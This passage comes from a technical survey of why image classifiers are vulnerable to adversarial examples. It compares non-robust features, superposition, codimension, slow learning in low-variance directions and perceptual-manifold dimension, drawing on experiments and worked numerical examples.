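Changing the images alone raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to select the features, but the new network remained far less robust than the adversarially trained one. Some of the gap arises because the constructed images differ from real photographs. In a version that started from random noise, robust accuracy was 62.5% on constructed test images and 48.3% on real ones.

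Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack. They measured a robust accuracy of about 19% at an l2 budget of 0.5, slightly below the original figure, and about 12% at an l∞ budget of 4/255. The l∞ budget allows l2 changes of up to 0.87, so the lower accuracy there is unsurprising. They conclude that cleaning the data cannot replace adversarial training.

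### Training on attacks with the attacker's labels

The other experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues attacked an ordinary network with an l2 budget of 0.5, pushing each CIFAR-10 training image towards a chosen wrong class, and then labelled the perturbed image with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and the whole training set would look mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested the network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

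In one version, they chose the wrong class at random, so visible features were almost useless for predicting the new label. In the other, they gave every class the label of the next class in the list, so visible features consistently indicated the wrong class.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
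| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The new networks recognised normal photographs without having seen correct labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

The next-class version is the stronger test. A network that relied on visible features would label test images of dogs as the next class. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave this shifted label to 16.2% of test images and the correct label to 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, the new network gave the shifted label to 65.5% of test images and the correct label to 5.8%. Attacks on a robust network evidently added few useful non-robust patterns.

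The random version is flawed because an attack may also add faint traces of visible features from the target class, and a new network could learn from those. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%. This leaves most of the accuracy unexplained, though the traces could account for more than this minimum.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports non-robust features in medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than ordinary ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that happen to point to the wrong class.

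### How many weak clues make accuracy and robustness conflict

High dimension allows a classifier to combine clues that are almost worthless individually. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built an example with labels y = ±1 and two kinds of input value:

- one strong value, x₁, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise;
- d weak values, each of which follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d.

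A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. The average of the weak values has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by 2η can shift the mean of every weak value from ηy to −ηy, which lowers this classifier's accuracy to 0.13%.

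| | d = 100 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from one weak value | 61.8% | 52.2% | 50.3% |
| Accuracy from all weak values | 99.87% | 99.87% | 99.87% |
| Change per value that reverses them | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.015 |

As d grows, each clue can be weaker without reducing total accuracy, and the attacker needs a smaller change to reverse it. With a fixed budget of 0.1 per value, the attacker can fully reverse every clue once d reaches 3,600. If η stayed the same, adding dimensions would not make the attack easier, because the attacker would still need to change each value by 2η. The example resembles the linearity explanation, in which small changes also add up, but here the weak weights are the right ones to learn for accuracy.

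Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the conflict. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is e, its robust accuracy against this attack is at most 19e. The argument compares attacked inputs with natural ones:

1. After the attack, an input from class +1 has weak values that look exactly like those of class −1. Its strong value is still +1 in 95% of cases.
2. The same combination, a strong value of +1 with weak values typical of class −1, occurs naturally in 5% of inputs from class −1.
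3. To resist the attack, the classifier must answer +1 on this combination. That answer is an error on the natural inputs.
4. The combination is 95/5 = 19 times as common among attacked inputs as among natural ones, so each point of ordinary error can buy at most 19 points of robust accuracy. The remaining combinations offer a worse rate.

A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 99.9% has at most 1.9%. More data cannot raise this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution. The limit would disappear if the strong value always matched the label.

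In this example, ordinary training produces a classifier that fails under attack, even though relying on x₁ would give 95% accuracy with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a simple linear classifier finds this robust solution. They saw a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST. Training on only the pixels most strongly related to the label gave a robust classifier without adversarial training, and adding pixels less strongly related to the label raised accuracy but reduced robustness.

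One objection is that the attack changes the correct answer. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) requires that an adversarial example's most likely label under the data distribution stay the same after the change, and the attacked inputs usually fail this test. The weak values of a typical attacked input favour the new class by odds of about e¹⁸, or 66 million to one, while x₁ favours the old class by at most 19 to one. Someone who knew the distribution would therefore agree with the classifier's new answer. The attack succeeds under the corrupted-instance definition, which keeps the original label, but usually not under the error-region definition.

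The other objection is that accuracy and robustness may not conflict for photographs. Yang and colleagues concluded from the gaps between sampled images of different classes that the conflict is not intrinsic to image classification. But the feature theory does not depend on this conflict. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet ordinary training produces a non-robust one.

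### Attacks that contain no useful features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples do not depend on useful features. His attack on a CIFAR-10 network f also uses ten other networks, trained separately on the same data. Each step changes the image so that f moves towards the wrong class while the other ten still give the correct label. Patterns that are real evidence for the wrong class should affect all eleven networks, so the attack avoids such patterns and targets weaknesses specific to f.

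Nakkiran tested the attack with a budget of 8/255 per value, measured how often it transferred to a freshly trained network, and repeated the next-class experiment with the perturbed images.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against f | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a new network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the attacks: correct label on normal images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
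| After training on the attacks: shifted label on normal images | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The new attack works almost as well against f, but another network trained on its examples learns nothing useful about the target class. Ordinary networks therefore have both kinds of weakness, and the attack method determines which one is exploited. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs".

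Ilyas and colleagues found that the new network relied more on non-robust features than on visible ones, but in the PGD column it gave the shifted label more often than the correct one. With an l2 budget of 2.5, Nakkiran found more correct labels (33.2%) than shifted ones (27.3%). PGD perturbations contained useful patterns in every case, but whether a network relies more on those patterns than on visible features depends on details of the attack and the training.

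Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data have no vulnerable direction. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to each pixel value. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels, changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. The vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, which forces the network's output to change sharply around individual images.

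Ilyas and colleagues replied in a comment on Nakkiran's article that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, removing the other weaknesses will not make a network robust. This answers the objection to their proposed cause but leaves open how much of the vulnerability non-robust features explain.

Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to dismiss. The definition finds non-robust features in any dataset, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same values on all real data and differs only elsewhere. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is too broad in some respects. They rely on their experiments for the stronger claim that the perturbations contain patterns shared by real images, since a network could not otherwise learn to classify real images from the perturbations.

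### Other ways of training

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller ImageNet with 200 classes. They then trained networks in four ways:

- supervised learning, which uses labels;
- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to recognise altered copies of the same image;
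- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts of an image;
- diffusion, in which it removes noise from an image.

To compare the results, they trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy after training on natural images. On CIFAR-10, robust images scored at least 0.79 with all four methods, while non-robust images scored as little as 0.31. The differences on Tiny-ImageNet were larger:

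| Tiny-ImageNet | Robust images | Non-robust images |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Diffusion | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method. They also tested features from networks trained without labels, and these did not carry over to other training methods either.

This result is consistent with the finding that supervised classifiers use non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's usefulness by its relation to a label, and there is no particular reason for training without labels to preserve a pattern that only helps to predict them. But the result weakens the claim that the data alone determine the vulnerability, because different training methods learned different fragile patterns from the same photographs.

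### Three features in two dimensions

A different explanation, superposition, is that features become fragile because of how a network stores them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. This works well when few features are active at once. The relevant dimension is the hidden width m, relative to the number of features n.

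Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1. The layer holds the sum of all aᵢvᵢ. To read feature j, the network measures how far this sum extends along vⱼ:

reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The second term is interference. It vanishes if all the directions are at right angles, which is impossible when n is larger than m.

This example places three features in two dimensions, in two possible arrangements. At the start, feature 1 has strength 1 and the others have strength 0. An attacker then raises feature 2's strength to 0.5.

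| Directions of features 1, 2 and 3 | Readings before | Readings after |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, 120° and 240° | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 |
| 0°, 90° and 45° | 1, 0, 0.71 | 1, 0.5, 1.06 |

In the even arrangement, raising feature 2 lowers the readings of both other features, but feature 1 still has the highest. In the uneven arrangement, raising feature 2 gives feature 3 the highest reading, although feature 3 is absent from the input. A classifier that picks the highest reading gives the wrong answer there, even though feature 1 is still twice as strong as feature 2.

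The best attack in the uneven arrangement changes all three features, feature 2 more than twice as much as either of the others. An l2 change of 0.36 is enough to produce the wrong answer. If each feature had its own dimension, the attacker would need an l2 change of 0.71 and would have to make feature 3 as strong as feature 1, which would also change the correct answer.

The effect grows with the number of features per dimension. If the directions of n features are spread evenly in m dimensions, an attacker with a fixed l2 limit can shift one reading √(n/m) times as far as without superposition. This factor is 1.2 for three features in two dimensions and 2.2 for 100 features in 20. If the limit instead applies to each feature separately, the factor for 100 features in 20 dimensions can reach about 21, because many small overlaps add up.

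### Experiments with superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested this explanation on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active, since networks pack rare features more densely. Across 30 networks, those with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks designed for individual features. Vulnerability dropped temporarily when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

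In a test of the reverse direction, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, and ordinary networks had about twice as much interference on average as robust ones.

The evidence from large networks is less direct because nobody knows their true features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than that of ordinary ones, as expected if robust networks have less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features near the end of the network from 126 to 351. But they had no way to change the superposition in a ResNet-18 and observe the effect on its robustness.

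Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found evidence against a simple link between superposition and robustness. They estimated how many neurons a layer would need to represent its features without interference. Adversarial training made networks more robust, but it raised this number on simple tasks when the network had ample capacity and lowered it on complex tasks or when capacity was limited. The experiments covered several architectures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. A network can therefore become more robust without reducing superposition, although reducing it may still help.

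The two explanations may also be connected. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same small networks but made 30 features strong and 70 weak, to represent robust and non-robust ones. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features at all four activity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. This suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. However, the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so discarding the weak ones hardly hurt the network's performance. Real non-robust features can be much more useful for prediction, as the relabelling experiments show.

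Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) ran the best-controlled test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the revised version of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their inputs contain separate pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The correct label is therefore known even after an attack changes the input, and they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

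The network squeezes the evidence through m dimensions with a matrix Wₑ and then reads out each class c along a direction w_c. For an l2 budget, the change that most favours class k over class j is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

An attacker should therefore change each piece of evidence according to how its direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes. PGD's perturbations nearly matched this formula, with a cosine similarity (where 1 means identical directions) of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions had a similarity of 0. Superposition was enough to create adversarial examples in this task. When the hidden layer had one dimension per class, which removed superposition, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested.

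Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. They measured how much each successful attack affected classes other than its source and target, and compared this with the overlap between class directions. When the layer had 2 dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89. With 10 dimensions, attacks still succeeded, but the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap between classes thus explains the form of attacks when the layer is very narrow, but only a small part of it when there are as many dimensions as classes.

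Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Attackers use whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and superposition may be a minor weakness in some networks. But they measured only the final layer, so superposition in earlier layers could still cause the remaining attacks.

### Why attacks transfer between models

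If two networks learn the same non-robust features, an attack that reverses those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on next-class images made by attacking a ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from these images presumably pick up features more like the ResNet-50's, and attacks on the ResNet-50 transferred more often to ordinary networks with those architectures. Nakkiran's attacks fit the same trend, since they hardly transfer and other networks learn almost nothing from the images they produce.

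The superposition account adds the condition that the networks store their features in similar arrangements. Rotating all the feature directions together makes no difference, because their overlaps stay the same. Stevinson and colleagues varied how the pieces of evidence occurred together in the training data, then compared networks trained from different random weights.

| How evidence occurs together | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
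|---|---|---|
| Independently | Low | 5% |
| In pairs | Intermediate | 33% |
| In one overall pattern across all classes | Nearly identical | 98% |

All these networks solved the same task using the same evidence, so shared features alone do not guarantee transfer. Many patterns in real images occur together, which would push separately trained networks towards similar arrangements. In the vision transformers, the overlaps between classes were indeed very similar across training runs.

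Li and colleagues found that the training method affects transfer more than the architecture does. Attacks transferred well among three supervised architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s. Both explanations are consistent with this, because a different method may give a network different features or a different arrangement. Neither predicts a transfer rate for commercial multimodal models, whose data and training may differ from those of the attacker's model in several ways.

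### Predictions for wider models and larger datasets

| Change | Non-robust features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, same data | No direct effect | Less vulnerable if the number of stored features stays the same |
| More data of the same kind, same width | Ordinary training stays vulnerable; adversarial training improves | No prediction unless the model learns more features |
| More varied data, same width | Depends on which new features predict the label | More vulnerable if the model stores more features |
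| Wider model and more varied data | No prediction | Depends on whether features or width grow faster |
| More pixels, same subjects | More vulnerable if many weaker clues become useful | No prediction unless the model stores more features |

Non-robust features are properties of the data and the task, so nothing in ordinary training would make a wider network ignore them, and it may even learn more of them. More data of the same kind helps the network estimate weakly predictive features accurately, which improves ordinary accuracy but not robustness. Adversarial training discards those features, which leaves less information to learn from in each image, so Ilyas and colleagues expect it to need more examples. This would explain why robust accuracy improves with data, but it gives no formula for how fast.

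Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training images, adversarial training improved accuracy on unperturbed images, most clearly on MNIST. As they added more images, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. The theory accounts for the loss, since an ordinary network with enough data can exploit weak clues that a robust one must ignore. Weaknesses like those in Nakkiran's black and white images could behave differently, because they come from fitting wrong labels rather than from useful clues.

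Under superposition, the attacker's advantage depends on n/m, the number of features per dimension. Doubling the width while n stays fixed halves this ratio and, in the even arrangement, reduces the advantage by a factor of √2. But a wider model trained on more varied data may also store more features, and the theory doesn't specify how fast n grows. Extra width may also go unused. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, in vision transformers with a width of 384, the number of dimensions the networks used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and class overlap rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

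Gorton and Lewis suggest that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, a model must give up some capacity in order to become robust. Bereska and colleagues' results make this loss less certain for networks with spare capacity. Neither theory predicts the robust accuracy of a model of a given size, so researchers have to measure the effect of scale.

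## Directions in input space that the data never occupy

Non-robust features and superposition concern patterns that networks learn from their training images. Another group of theories concerns the parts of input space that those images don't occupy. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and training corrects a network's answers only there. Elsewhere, the answers depend largely on the network's random starting weights and how it extrapolates.

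Codimension is the input dimension minus the intrinsic dimension of the data. If photographs of one CIFAR-10 class vary in about 20 independent ways, the codimension is about 3,050. Images on a curved surface can spread over many more straight directions than the surface has dimensions. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional, because one angle locates any point on it, but it extends in two straight directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 98 straight directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 images and 216 account for 95%, which leaves 5% for the other 2,856.

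### A thin surface inside a thick tube

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell treat each class as a k-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional input space. To resist changes of length up to ε, a classifier must be right everywhere within ε of the surface. They call this region a tube. The tube extends in all d dimensions, but the data lie only on the k-dimensional surface, so a classifier can make no errors on the data and still be wrong in much of the tube.

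Adversarial training does not fully solve this, because it covers only a ball around each training point. With n training points and a surface of k-dimensional volume V, the balls fill at most this share of the tube:

n · (εᵏ/V) · π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. Suppose the surface is a flat plane (k = 2) and the training points form a square grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the plane. The share is then at most π/d, or 0.1% for d = 3,072. For a flat surface with 20 dimensions, it is about 10⁻²⁰. In high codimension, most of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge, and a point there is inside a ball only if it is almost directly above a training point.

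This is a worst case because it assumes that training guarantees nothing outside the balls. Real networks may extrapolate well from one ball to the next. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on two parallel planes a distance of 2 apart. After adversarial training with perturbations of up to 1, attacks still succeeded with perturbations smaller than 1, and the size they needed shrank as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points helped but did not solve the problem.

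With only 450 training points, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest one, resisted every attack on the planes. A change in an unused direction moves an input equally far from both planes, so it doesn't affect which plane is closer. High codimension gives an attacker more directions to try, but they help only if changes along them affect the classifier's output.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of attacks on networks that separate two concentric circles. In two dimensions, 88% of perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, compared with 11% of random directions. At codimension 500, 93% of perturbations were that close to perpendicular, but so are almost all random directions. Only the low-dimensional result is therefore good evidence that attacks point away from the data more often than chance.

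### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues explain why a network would respond to directions absent from its training data. In a two-layer ReLU network, neuron i multiplies the input by its weights wᵢ, and each training step changes wᵢ by a combination of training inputs. If no training input has a component in some direction, no step changes wᵢ in that direction, so that part of wᵢ keeps its random starting value. The theorems about random networks did not cover training, but training leaves the weights in these directions unchanged.

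Suppose the data lie in a flat subspace that leaves out ℓ of the d directions, and a share a of the neurons is active on a given input. With standard starting weights, the length of the gradient in the missing directions is very likely to lie between

√(aℓ/2d) and √(2aℓ/d)

For CIFAR-10, with ℓ = 2,856 and half of the neurons active, these limits are 0.48 and 0.96. A typical input has length √d, or about 55, on the theorem's scale. If the network's score is 3 and the gradient stays constant, changing the input by a length of between 3 and 6 can bring the score to zero.

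A second theorem proves that such a change exists, and that the same direction works for every input. To lower the score, the attacker adds up the unused parts of the weights of all neurons that lower it, and subtracts those of all neurons that raise it. However, the proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), where m is the number of neurons. This limits the network to 8 neurons for a 32 by 32 image and about 200 for a 224 by 224 one. Melamed and colleagues attribute this limit to their method of proof. The guaranteed length is also large. For the smaller image, it is about 47 times the score if a quarter of the neurons are active and push towards the other label. The theorem therefore helps predict how attacks scale, but not their actual size.

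*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar et al., 2024) proves that, in two-layer ReLU networks, a larger codimension makes off-data attacks easier without reducing accuracy on the data.

The explanation suggests two remedies, starting with smaller weights and using weight decay, which shrinks the unused weights at every step while nothing in the data pushes them back up. Melamed and colleagues tried smaller starting weights in three-layer networks, using MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional linear subspace. This made the networks harder to attack, but had almost no effect on attacks restricted to that subspace. The result is good evidence that the unused weights cause vulnerability, because the remedy worked only where the theory predicts. The theory can't fully explain vulnerability on photographs, because standard image networks usually train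 with weight decay and are still vulnerable, and photographs vary at least slightly in nearly every direction.

### Directions that training learns slowly

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, consider directions in which the data vary a little. Gradient descent uses one step size for all directions, and it has to be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most, which is where the data vary most. In a direction with standard deviation σ, each step then multiplies the remaining error by roughly

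1 − (σ/σ_max)²

If σ is a hundredth of the largest standard deviation, halving the error takes about 7,000 steps. The proofs, in the 2024 draft *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, cover logistic regression and two-layer linear networks.

Slow learning harms robustness only if the directions of high variance do not separate the classes. The draft's example is telling birds from insects by wing length and the presence of a beak. Wing length varies widely and is enough to classify most of the animals, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. A robust classifier would give the beak a large weight. Gradient descent quickly learns to use wing length, which makes the loss small, and then learns to use the beak very slowly. Training seems complete while the decision boundary is still close to many examples.

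In the two-value example of Ilyas and colleagues, a large weight on the low-variance value made the classifier fragile because the class averages were only 0.2 apart in that direction, so an attacker could easily cross the gap. The slow-learning account instead depends on photographs having wide gaps between classes in low-variance directions, like the gap between having a beak and not having one. Its experiments do not measure these gaps.

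The experiments instead continued ordinary training for far longer than usual. The training loss was close to zero after about 10 passes through the data, but accuracy under PGD kept rising. After 1,000 passes with a second-order optimiser, which adjusts the step size to the curvature in each direction, this accuracy reached about 80% on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, compared with the 3.5% that Mądry and colleagues had measured after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with a standard optimiser gave about 60% at 8/255, higher than the 47% the draft quotes for adversarial training.

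These results need a stronger test. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which becomes tiny when the loss is almost zero, so the attack may fail even if an adversarial example is nearby. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2025) reports that networks with no obvious source of gradient masking resisted two of the attacks in AutoAttack, and attributes this resistance to masking. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients grew considerably when they prolonged ordinary training, the opposite of what this account predicts. Haldar and colleagues saw no gain in networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales signals between layers.

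Their explanation of adversarial training is better supported. In directions where the original images vary little, the perturbed images vary more, so the model learns faster there. This agrees with what Ilyas and colleagues proved for classes with Gaussian distributions.

### Attacks that stay on the data surface

Some adversarial examples stay on the surface formed by legitimate data, but others leave it. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele generated images of letters from 1,000 fonts by shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting them. Because they knew these rules, they could search for the legitimate image closest to any attacked one. It was almost always the image from before the attack, so the attacks had moved almost straight away from the surface. Most random changes would also do this when the surface has few dimensions.

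They then attacked the numbers that control the shift, rotation and other transformations, so every result was still a legitimate letter. These attacks also succeeded, though they were much harder to find. For handwritten characters, the rules were unknown, so they used a trained generator instead. One such attack removed the tail of an 8.

Training on more images made networks more resistant to attacks on the surface, much as it reduced ordinary errors, but did not change their resistance to the usual attacks. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues draw a similar distinction in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*: training on off-surface examples improves robustness, while training on on-surface examples improves accuracy on new data. Codimension can explain only off-surface adversarial errors. These are probably the more common kind, since most of the adversarial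 errors Kindermans and Staats found lay outside the data distribution.

### The perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues look beyond the data to a network's whole perceptual manifold for a class, which here means every possible image that it assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9. They sample this set as follows:

1. Start with pure noise, in which every pixel value is random between 0 and 1.
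2. Change the image slightly in the direction that most increases the log-probability of the class.
3. Move any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeds 0.9.

They estimate the dimension of up to a million such samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λⱼ along the samples' main directions:

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

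If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the variances in those three directions are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is about 1.5, because one direction has most of the variance.

The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ^(−d). For μ = 1.1, this probability is 83% in 2 dimensions and 15% in 20, so neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so the values for networks are lower bounds.

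| | Network: participation ratio | Network: neighbour estimate | Photographs: participation ratio | Photographs: neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network (3,072 values) | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" (3,072 values) | 2,650 | at least 412 | 10 | 21 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms (150,528 values) | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |
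| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet (150,528 values) | over 130,000 | not measured | about 20 | not measured |

Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, they infer that a network classifies exponentially more images as cats than people do. A set of images that extends in nearly every direction should also pass close to every image outside it, which would explain adversarial examples.

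They illustrate the argument with a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. Its expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. In each direction, the difference between two random points has a variance of 1/6. Where the ellipsoid has no extent, the whole difference counts, which gives the first term. In its own d directions, the centre is about √(d/6) away, and the ellipsoid covers R of that.

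| Ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions | Distance from a random image |
|---|---|
| 20 dimensions, R at least 2 | 22.6 |
| 250 dimensions, R at least 7 | 21.7 |
| 3,060 dimensions, R at least 23 | 1.4 |
| 3,072 dimensions, R = 1 | 21.6 |

The last row shows that dimension alone does not bring a set close to other images, since a small ball can have the full dimension of the input space and still be far from almost every other point. When Salvatore and colleagues chose radii to match the estimated volume of the standard network's manifold, the squared distance was about 50, which is a distance of about 7. That is much less than the distance between two random images, but four times the largest l2 change that a limit of 8/255 allows.

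To test the idea on real networks, they compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench. The more robust ones had lower-dimensional manifolds, and searches starting from noise had to move further to reach them. Plots show both trends clearly, though the paper gives no correlation coefficients. Searches starting from photographs covered slightly shorter distances, which correlated strongly with the distances from noise. ImageNet classifiers showed the same trends.

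### Does the dimension explain the vulnerability?

The comparison with people is uneven because it uses optimised noise for networks but ordinary photographs for people. People still recognise a cat after a tiny change to any pixel, so strictly speaking the set of images they accept as cats also has all 3,072 dimensions, though nobody has sampled the whole set.

The starting noise also largely determines the result for standard networks. This noise varies equally in every direction, and a million samples of it would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The standard network's ratio of 3,060 is almost the same, so the search barely changed the noise before the network was confident. This is the same adversarial vulnerability, measured on noise instead of photographs. If the searches started from images of a single random colour, the samples from the same network would probably vary in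 only a few directions.

For the same reason, the link between dimension and distance is partly automatic. A long search can erase the variation in the starting noise that a short one preserves. For the lowest-dimensional manifolds, the squared distance was about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random images, so little of the original noise can have remained.

A robust classifier can also have a high dimension. Tanay and Griffin's classifier for 100 by 100 images has no adversarial examples. It ignores the noisy left half of each image and checks whether the right half is black or white. Suppose it classifies an image as "white" with high confidence when the right half's average brightness reaches 0.8. The search would then brighten the right half and leave the left half as noise, giving a participation ratio of about 9,000 out of 10,000.

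An earlier method avoids the noise but has a similar weakness. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took a training image from another class and searched for the target class only within a random flat slice through that image. If the search needs a slice of s dimensions to succeed, they estimate the dimension of the target set as D − s. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line will usually miss a given line but a random plane will usually meet it, so the given line has dimension 3 − 2 = 1. They estimated more than 3,000 dimensions for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes of a standard network. But almost any line crosses a flat boundary if it is long enough, so the method would give 3,071 even for a linear classifier, however far its boundary is from the data.

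Fort and colleagues also found higher dimensions in networks that were better at classifying images with random noise, blur and other corruptions, while Salvatore and colleagues found lower dimensions in networks that resist adversarial attacks. The results do not necessarily conflict, because the two teams studied different kinds of robustness and measured dimension differently. But they show that a lower dimension is not a general sign of a more reliable network.

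The test of CLIP included a nonsense prompt made of random letters. Its manifold had about the same dimension as those of meaningful prompts, and all the samples looked like noise. The dimension is therefore little evidence of how CLIP represents a bedroom, but the test does show that an attacker can steer noise towards practically any text. Images on the manifold had to have a similarity of 0.6 with the text, while matching photographs usually score about 0.3, so the manifold leaves out typical photographs of what the prompt describes.

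The measure is more informative for the most robust networks. Their participation ratio is about 250, far below that of the starting noise, so the samples must reflect what the network requires. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dog and horse had ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and some were recognisable. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and the samples still looked like noise. Adversarial training on small changes to photographs evidently also changes which distant, unnatural inputs a network accepts, an effect that robust accuracy alone would not have predicted. But these are correlations among networks that already differed in robustness. To show that dimension is a cause, someone would have to reduce it directly and find that robustness improves.

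### Predictions for larger models trained in the usual way

Adding parameters does not change which directions the data never occupy. In Melamed and colleagues' formula, the gradient depends on the share of neurons that are active, not on their number, so a wider network should be about as vulnerable as a narrow one. More images of the same kind would not help, but more varied images could fill some of the empty directions. If Haldar and colleagues are right, more training steps should also help, provided the narrow directions separate the classes.

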